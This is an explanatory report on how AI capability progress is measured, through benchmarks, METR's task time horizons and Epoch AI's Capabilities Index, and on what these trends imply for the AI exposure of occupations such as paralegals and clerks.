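# Which AI Capabilities Are Improving Fastest, and Which Occupations They Will Expose

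## What exposure means and how progress is measured

An occupation's exposure is the degree to which current or expected AI could perform its tasks or greatly speed them up. Economists, government agencies and AI companies publish exposure scores for hundreds of occupations. Most of these scores reflect what AI systems could do at one date, but the systems keep improving, at different speeds in different kinds of task. Researchers track each kind separately as a capability dimension, such as mathematics, software, computer use or physical manipulation. They measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark trend can show in advance which occupations will become more exposed, but only if the trend continues and the benchmark captures something those jobs require.

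### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Exposure concerns what AI could do at work, adoption is its actual use there, and displacement is the resulting loss of jobs or hours. Paralegals, who prepare documents and research for lawyers, become exposed once a model can draft those documents well, even if no law firm has bought it. Cost, confidentiality rules or habit may delay adoption for years. Even then, adoption may not displace anyone, because a firm that drafts faster may take on more cases. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) defines displacement as a net fall in the demand for labour, after counting both the work AI takes over and the extra work that higher productivity brings.

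In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five exposure measures to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high. The bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, or estimates of how likely AI is to be adopted. A low category does not mean that an occupation is safe. The categories rank occupations relative to one another, so some would be rated "very high" even if AI could do very little.

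Two of the bureau's five measures estimate observed exposure from records of what people use AI for. They come closer to measuring adoption, but each covers only the users of one company's products. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) points out that AI may be unable to do a task with no recorded use on Anthropic's Claude, or people may be doing it with a specialised product whose usage data Anthropic cannot see.

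### Occupations as weighted lists

Most researchers score occupations using descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database. Its *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation. Workers report whether a task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of them find it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

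O\*NET also describes each occupation by skills and by 52 abilities, which are lasting human attributes such as written comprehension or manual dexterity. It rates each skill and ability on its importance to the occupation and the level required. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the example of speaking, which is important for both lawyers and paralegals, although lawyers need it at level 70 out of 100 and paralegals at only 54. An AI system might therefore be good enough at a skill for one occupation but not for another that also depends on it.

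The Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a profile that draws on O\*NET data from 2022, shows what a task description looks like. The top five tasks are:

- preparing affidavits and correspondence and keeping the files (importance 86 out of 100);
- preparing legal documents such as briefs and contracts (84);
- preparing for trial, for instance by organising exhibits (79);
- investigating facts and law (78);
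- meeting clients and other professionals (77).

The same job looks different as a list of abilities. *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a web copy of O\*NET's ratings, lists written comprehension first at 78, oral comprehension and written expression at 75, and near vision at 72.

An exposure score is a weighted average over such a list. If task $i$ has exposure $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, then

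$$\text{exposure of the occupation} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

The choice of weights can change an occupation's score considerably. Suppose a rater gives the two document tasks 1, legal research ½, and trial preparation and meetings 0. Weighted by importance, paralegals score (86 + 84 + 39) / 404, or 0.52. But paralegals prepare affidavits several times a day and prepare for trial far less often. Weighted by rough yearly counts (say 750, 250, 4, 24 and 100, in the order above), the same ratings give 0.90. Neither figure is a share of working hours, since a trial may take weeks to prepare and O\*NET has no scale for how long a task takes. Mouchel and colleagues use estimated time shares, a sensible approximation that two of them, Bouquet and Sheffi, had derived in earlier work from the relevance and frequency answers.

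Most studies outside the United States use ISCO, the international classification of occupations. It has four levels, the most detailed of which has 436 categories. For example, a family doctor falls under professionals, then health professionals, then medical doctors, then generalist medical practitioners. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers at the International Labour Organization built their exposure scores from a Polish catalogue of 29,753 tasks because ISCO has no detailed task lists. Anyone who applies one set of scores to many countries also assumes that clerks in Warsaw and Nairobi do much the same tasks.

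### From a benchmark trend to an occupation

Using a rising benchmark score to support a claim about paralegals in three years' time requires a series of inferences. Each inference needs its own assumption, and if any one fails, the score no longer supports the claim.

The forecast assumes that the trend will keep the same shape, but it is often impossible to tell from past data what that shape is. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to measurements for which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had fitted an exponential curve. The S-curve levelled off soon after the data ended, while METR's curve kept rising at an increasing rate. The S-curve had the lowest error of the three growth curves that the paper tried, but that error was measured on existing data from a small number of models, so the good fit is weak evidence about later years.

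Inferring a capability from a benchmark score assumes that the benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability in its name. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, point out that we can observe only a model's performance, not its capability. A model that answers grade-school word problems correctly may have "multi-step mathematical reasoning", or something narrower. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it does not predict performance on awkward numbers, which are common in real invoices. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*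 (2025) sets a stricter standard for inferring an ability from a score, requiring a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to others, and test data that sample the behaviour the theory links to it. Few benchmark trends in the exposure literature come with either.

Researchers link AI capabilities to tasks in three ways. One is to estimate which human abilities AI is advancing on and look up how heavily each occupation relies on them. Another is to have people or language models read task descriptions and judge whether AI could do the work or greatly reduce the time it takes. The third is to test AI on the tasks themselves and grade what it produces.

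Matching and rating both rest on the assumption that a system with the right capability can do the task as it occurs at work. But a task that looks suitable from its description may depend on physical access, a real-time conversation, or someone who will answer for the result. Raters may also not know enough to notice this. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI and work and observed that people who know a job often do not know what AI can do, and vice versa. Averaging many raters' scores removes individual quirks but not gaps in knowledge that the raters share. Testing replaces their judgment with evidence but covers fewer tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler found that they could turn only 149 (7%) of 2,058 core tasks in business, management and computing occupations into a text-only exam without tools.

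The last step is to combine task scores into a score for the occupation. The weighted average assumes that tasks are independent and their exposure adds up, so an occupation with half its tasks exposed counts as half exposed, whichever half it is. All five measures behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics categories make this assumption. But real tasks come in sequences, and some are bottlenecks. If a lawyer must read every draft before it is sent out, faster drafting mostly means more drafts waiting for review. Putka and colleagues add that much of what makes someone good at a job is not on the task list, and they expect AI to affect that part less. If they are right, task-based scores overstate the exposure of whole jobs.

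### Why "fastest" depends on the scale

A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress does not produce a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the success rate $p$ with a logistic curve,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score responds. A model far below the difficulty scores near 0% and a model far above it scores near 100%. Only in between does the score rise roughly in line with capability. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and taking their logarithm undoes the curve:

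$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha (C - D)$$

This is the log-odds scale, on which equal gains in capability are equal steps. A model that starts at 50% and gains one unit of log-odds a year will score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. Its yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3, although its capability, as the formula defines it, grows at a constant rate.

Over the same period, the best score might rise from 40% to 60% on one benchmark and from 90% to 96% on another.

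| Scale | From 40% to 60% | From 90% to 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20 | +6 |
| Odds of success | 0.67 to 1.5 (× 2.25) | 9 to 24 (× 2.67) |
| Log-odds | +0.81 | +0.98 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 60 to 40 (down 33%) | 10 to 4 (down 60%) |

The first benchmark improved faster in points, but the second improved faster on every other measure, if the drop in failures is counted as a proportion. The last two rows also give different sizes for the second benchmark's lead. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) shows that a fixed step in log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant, while a fixed step in $-\ln(1-p)$ divides the failures by a constant. The two measures nearly coincide near the top of the range but differ lower down.

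The right scale depends on the work. When a firm's staff check every draft anyway, the firm gains in proportion to the number of usable drafts, so percentage points are a fair measure. A firm that wants to send documents out unchecked is concerned with failures, so the move from 90% to 96% is the bigger improvement for it.

Log-odds have their own weakness near the ceiling, where a few questions can change them a lot. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the odds from 24 to 32 if the score was 96%, but only from 1.50 to 1.56 if it was 60%. And if the answer key has four errors, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 96%.

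At that point the benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score so near its maximum that it no longer registers progress. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested for saturation by checking whether the five best models were statistically distinguishable, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. The exact count deserves some caution, because fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands when the researchers changed how strongly test size affects the estimated noise. The ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

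Benchmarks saturate at different times, which can distort comparisons between dimensions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracked the best scores from 2020 to 2025 and found that benchmarks passed 90% on different dates. In any given year, a dimension with an old benchmark may appear to have stalled, while one with a new benchmark appears to be improving quickly because its scores are still rising steeply.

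One way to avoid the ceiling on benchmark scores is to use an unbounded measure. The best known is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Progress on such a measure is naturally summarized by its doubling time. If the horizon goes from 10 minutes to 40 minutes in a year, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely bounded and unbounded measures are related. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%. The longest task it completes half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138. The same improvement raises its score from 90% to 95% on a benchmark of 10-step tasks, and from 37% to 61% on a benchmark of 100-step tasks. These gains differ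 even when measured in log-odds, since the odds of success double on the short tasks and rise 2.7-fold on the long ones. This arithmetic supports the paper's conclusion that choosing a metric is a substantive decision about which improvements matter.

A dimension can have a short doubling time and still be at a low level. For example, a dimension with a horizon of 2 minutes that doubles every four months would need more than five years to catch up with one that has a horizon of 8 hours and doubles every eight months, despite improving twice as fast. For an occupation whose tasks take an afternoon, the slower dimension is what matters now.

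Distance from human performance captures some of this. If people average 55% on the first benchmark in the table and 99% on the second, then AI has overtaken them on the first and still trails on the second, however the odds changed. But only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison to a human baseline, and Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition of saturation because they are so often missing or inconsistently measured. The baseline also depends on who took the test, so a model that beats the average volunteer on legal questions may still do much worse than a working paralegal.

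## METR's comparison of task length across domains

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as an amount of human work, so it allows comparisons between tasks as different as algebra and filling in a web form. METR introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025 and applied it to other domains that July. The July comparison is more useful for questions about occupations because most people do not write software for a living, but it uses the same method and has the same weaknesses.

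### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research. One that takes a person three seconds is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster. The estimate then takes four steps:

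1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR collected more than 800 attempts, and its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, with software that lets it run code and use tools. An automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure.
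3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%. This is the logistic curve of the previous section, with human time standing in for difficulty. On METR's tasks $\beta$ averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

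The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success at its horizon is 50% on average, but it varies by task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who found out which tasks the model does reliably could hand those over and keep the others.

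### From one hour to a working week

The measure became famous for the finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the first edition of the paper, in which the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. A later edition by Kwa and colleagues gives a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), with horizons ranging from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which was already above the long-run trend.

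Growth did speed up. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. Some of that change came from lower estimates for older models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

By then METR's suite had few tasks long enough to test the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributed the uncertainty to the shortage of very long tasks and to their human times, which were more often guesses than measurements. The choice of statistical method also started to affect the estimates. That March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of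 recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR found models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 59 minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, less than a fifth of a working week.

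The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, so the earlier suite's 16-hour limit does not necessarily apply. But a 40-hour horizon can be no more reliable than the measurements of how long people take on the longest tasks, which are the hardest to time.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when failed human attempts were counted, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people's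 speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they should and bias the doubling time.

### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* placed nine existing benchmarks on the same scale, relying almost entirely on published scores. A benchmark qualified if many frontier models had been tested on it and there was a way to estimate how long its tasks take people.

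Results were similar for science questions (the GPQA benchmark), mathematics contests (MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American school competition) and coding (LiveCodeBench and METR's own tasks). The best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more in all three domains, and these horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR's original result was therefore not unique to software engineering.

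In OSWorld, a model operates ordinary desktop programs from screenshots, and in WebArena, it works on websites through the code underlying each page. Time horizons on these computer-use benchmarks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the cluster, or about one to two and a half minutes when the coding horizon was 100 minutes, but they were doubling at a similar rate. Self-driving improved more slowly, with a doubling time of around 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

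These numbers are rougher than the original ones, starting with the human times. For MATH, co-author Thomas Kwa timed himself on practice questions. For the mock AIME, METR divided the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, it divided the length of recorded demonstrations by 0.72, because people succeeded on only 72% of the tasks.

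Many leaderboards also publish only a single percentage for each model, but METR needs scores on individual tasks, or at least separate scores for easy and hard ones, to fit both $h$ and $\beta$. In those cases METR assumed that $\beta$ was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and found the horizon at which the curve's average prediction over all the benchmark's tasks equalled the published score.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 1 minute and half take 16 minutes. If a model scores 50% overall, the method gives it a horizon of 4 minutes, because the curve then predicts 77% on the short tasks and 23% on the long ones. If the model scores 90%, the method gives a horizon of 92 minutes, far longer than any task in the benchmark. That estimate assumes a slope of 0.6, and if the true slope is 1.2, the horizon is only 36 minutes. Assuming the wrong slope causes much larger errors at the edges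 of a benchmark's range of task lengths than in the middle, where it does little harm.

METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, where it could compare the shortcut with a proper fit. The true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut greatly overestimated o4-mini's horizon from its high score. The two methods usually agreed within 25% on METR's own tasks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and describes its uncertainty there as high. The computer-use gap would remain even if the estimate were off by a factor of two or three, but "40 to 100" is not a margin of error.

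The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, but this was not true of video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this gradual decline would give it a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of footage, which is not a useful estimate. METR tested whether long irrelevant stretches of footage explained the result by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Success fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no decline.

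METR explains that a question about a long video may need no more steps of reasoning than a question about a short one. A person would also skip through the footage, so its length is a poor guide to how long they would take to answer. METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that other researchers later found human time to be a weak predictor of success on a broad range of workplace tasks as well.

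### A short horizon that grows fast

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of a little under two years, which is also METR's own estimate of how far computer use trailed the other domains. The gap is therefore not a good reason to think that screen-based office work is safe for a long time.

The table shows when a model would have an even chance of completing a computer task that takes a person an hour or a full day. An hour-long task might be a payroll clerk copying hours from timesheets into a payroll program and resolving the mismatches. The base case starts from a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025, and the other rows change the doubling time or the starting level.

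| Horizon in March 2025 | Doubling time | Reaches 1 hour | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4 months | November 2026 | late 2027 |
| 2 minutes | 6 months | August 2027 | early 2029 |
| 2 minutes | 20 months | 2033 | 2038 |
| 100 minutes | 20 months | already there | end of 2028 |

A skill whose time horizon began 50 times lower but doubles every four months reaches the eight-hour mark a year before one whose horizon doubles every 20 months. These dates are more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the starting level. If the starting horizon was really 1 minute, the dates in the first row move back by only four months, but a doubling time of six months instead of four delays the one-hour mark by about ten months and the eight-hour mark by about sixteen.

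This projection assumes that a rate from 2025 continued, so it does not establish that models reached an hour of screen work in November 2026. It also does not imply that the gap between computer use and coding will close. If task lengths in both domains double every four months, those in coding will remain 50 times as long as those in computer use, even as both pass the length of most office tasks. The ratio shrinks only if computer use grows faster. METR's computer-use figures date from March 2025, so they cannot show whether that has happened since. METR noted that it had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether those domains catch up or stall.

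One hint that computer use might catch up with other domains is that *OSWorld* traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which developers might fix without making the model any better at planning. METR was less sure, because models also did badly on WebArena, where inaccurate clicks seem a less likely cause.

A 50% success rate is too low for work such as payroll. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those at the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon has not been measured, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Any estimate therefore depends on the curve used to extrapolate. With a slope of 0.6, METR's logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon.

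Ord proposes a simpler curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If a model has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for a success rate $p$ is then

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord judges that this curve fits METR's early data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer. For the payroll clerk's hour, 99% reliability would require a 50% horizon of 70 hours on Ord's curve and 200 hours on METR's. At four months per doubling, that comes two to two and a half years after the date in the first row, at the end of 2028 or in mid-2029.

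Much clerical work doesn't require a long time horizon. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a data-entry clerk who types in 200 invoices a day is doing a two-minute task 200 times. An AI doing this job must be reliable over two minutes. The time horizon is the right measure for reconciling a month's accounts, because each correction can reveal a new discrepancy.

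### Whether equal doublings are equal gains

All these projections treat each doubling as the same amount of progress. METR's curve builds this in by assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$ that all the models share:

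$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $f$ converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. $f$ takes whatever shape best fits the data, as long as it never slopes downwards.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models to some groups of tasks and predicted results on others. Their predictions were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2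 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two versions' curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that their critique does not challenge the fast growth, and their estimates of ability $\alpha$, once rescaled, match METR's published points almost perfectly. METR's chart seems to track the models' ability well, but its scale in minutes is accurate in some places and misleading in others, and nobody can check it in advance. Among tasks that take weeks, difficulty may again rise little with length, in which case horizons will shoot up without much gain in ability, or it may rise steeply, and horizons will seem to stall.

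The problem is more immediate for computer use, because its 2-minute horizon is at the very start of the range where the software curve was flat. The curve for screen tasks may have a quite different shape. But if it has the same shape, the computer-use horizon could rise from 2 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement and then grow more slowly. In that case, the table above would be too pessimistic about half-hour tasks and too optimistic about day-long ones.

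### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, which few jobs do. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with office work, and the paper does not rule out a slower trend on the full range of work that software engineers do.

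Familiarity with the job makes an even larger difference. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve issues in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means work that takes a capable newcomer two hours, and an experienced employee might do the same work in 7 to 24 minutes. In occupations where people stay for years and rely heavily on what they have learned on the job, exposure will come later than the headline horizon suggests.

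The November 2026 update also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same summary says METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's judgment unless an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful, but the ratings have improved. OpenAI reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks set by employees than on METR's original suite.

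The trend is therefore direct evidence for only a few occupations, namely software developers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists. The evidence is thinner for clerks who work through software screens, and its most recent cross-domain figures are from 2025. METR says its nine benchmarks probably favour fast-moving domains, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also the easiest to train a model on. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Management and nursing, which it calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the benchmarks. METR's comparison gives no horizon or doubling time for tasks such as settling a dispute between two employees or noticing that a patient is getting worse.

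## Epoch's capabilities index and its mathematics and software versions

METR needs to know how long a task takes people before it can place the task on its scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not require human completion times. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and it has separate versions for mathematics and software. These versions help show whether it is worth forecasting each capability dimension separately, but they cannot show which field is improving faster because of how they are calculated.

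### One scale for models and benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the logistic curve from the first section, so the log-odds of a score equal $\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$. Each model has one capability $C_m$, and each benchmark has its own difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$.

A computer estimates all these values together by searching for the set that brings the predicted scores closest to the real ones across all models and benchmarks. The paper had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores are tolerable because the benchmarks have models in common.

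A small case shows how this works. Epoch AI lists scores for GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two small OpenAI models, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on the mock AIME. Suppose nobody had given nano the mock AIME:

| | FrontierMath | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 78% |
| GPT-5 nano | 8% | ? |

If both slopes are 1 and FrontierMath's difficulty is 0, each model's capability equals the log-odds of its FrontierMath score. Mini's 19% gives it a capability of −1.45, and nano's 8% gives it −2.44. Mini's 78% on the mock AIME is +1.27 in log-odds, so that benchmark's difficulty must be −1.45 − 1.27 = −2.72. Nano's capability is 0.27 above that difficulty, so the formula predicts that nano will score 57% on the mock AIME.

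But the prediction depends on the guessed slopes, and would fall to 33% if the mock AIME's slope were 2. Two models are too few to determine the slopes, which is why the method leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores and works best with many models per benchmark.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum and no human reference point. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) points out that difficulty here means difficulty for language models, so an employer cannot tell from a score of 170 whether the model is better than a working accountant.

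### Fourteen points a year

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The record rose from 137 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

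An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress on the index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Progress roughly doubled in speed, but the estimated date of the change depends on the method.

Epoch AI refits all scores together when new models or results arrive, so a model's published score can change after release even if nobody has retested it. This makes recent comparisons awkward. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By October 23, the scores were 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

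Frontier models are especially sensitive to this because their scores fall outside the range between the two pinned scores. If new data brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 10% closer together in raw units, a model 16 points above GPT-5 would gain almost 2 points. Astra may also have gained from new tests of its own, and its two published totals are not enough to separate the two effects.

Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to data from September 1 passes through 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. It does not reach 174 until April 2027, so the two models appear to be five months ahead of the trend.

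But the trend line and the new score come from different fits, and Astra's score rose by 3 points between them. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points above Astra's revised 169 after a little over two months, when the trend would have added 2 to 3. That is still fast, but it is a single comparison between two models.

### Why the domain versions cannot show growth rates

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates a mathematics or software score by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the overall fit and re-estimating each model's capability using only its scores in that domain. A mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

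Lee reports that Astra, which scored 166 overall at the time, set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Astra's 6-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of frontier growth. Anthropic's Claude models have scored higher in software than in mathematics for most generations, although Epoch AI found that the mathematics scores of two 2026 models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within a point of their overall scores.

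The index also has a cybersecurity version, which uses 34 extra benchmarks because the general index contains almost none on that subject. Mantell and Stewart score both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 171 on this version, but warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI says its method scales every domain to grow at the overall pace, so none of these figures shows how fast one domain is improving relative to the others. If models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in everything else, their scores on mathematics benchmarks would climb from 10% to 90% over half as many points of the overall index, and the joint fit would estimate a slope twice as steep. Calculating a mathematics score with that steeper slope would turn the rapid gains back into an ordinary number of points. The domain versions can show that one company's models are pulling ahead in mathematics,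 but METR's doubling times, though rough, are better evidence on whether mathematics is improving faster than other fields.

Scores on mathematics benchmarks are also approaching the maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks in the 2025 fit, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on it, so further progress in mathematics will barely change scores on that benchmark.

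### One common factor or several

The *Engineering Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores models for a single profession. It weights engineering knowledge at 30%, science and reasoning at 20% each, and coding and multi-step knowledge work at 15% each. If all five components rise together, the weights hardly matter, and one forecast of general capability would do for every profession, even if an index for nurses or clerks used different weights. But if training on code improves only coding, the weights matter a great deal, and each component needs its own forecast.

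The success of a single index is evidence for a common factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports how much of the variation in scores one number per model can explain, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures are inflated because the same scores were used in the fit. In a better test, the single number predicted METR's time horizons with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

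The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. One was general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

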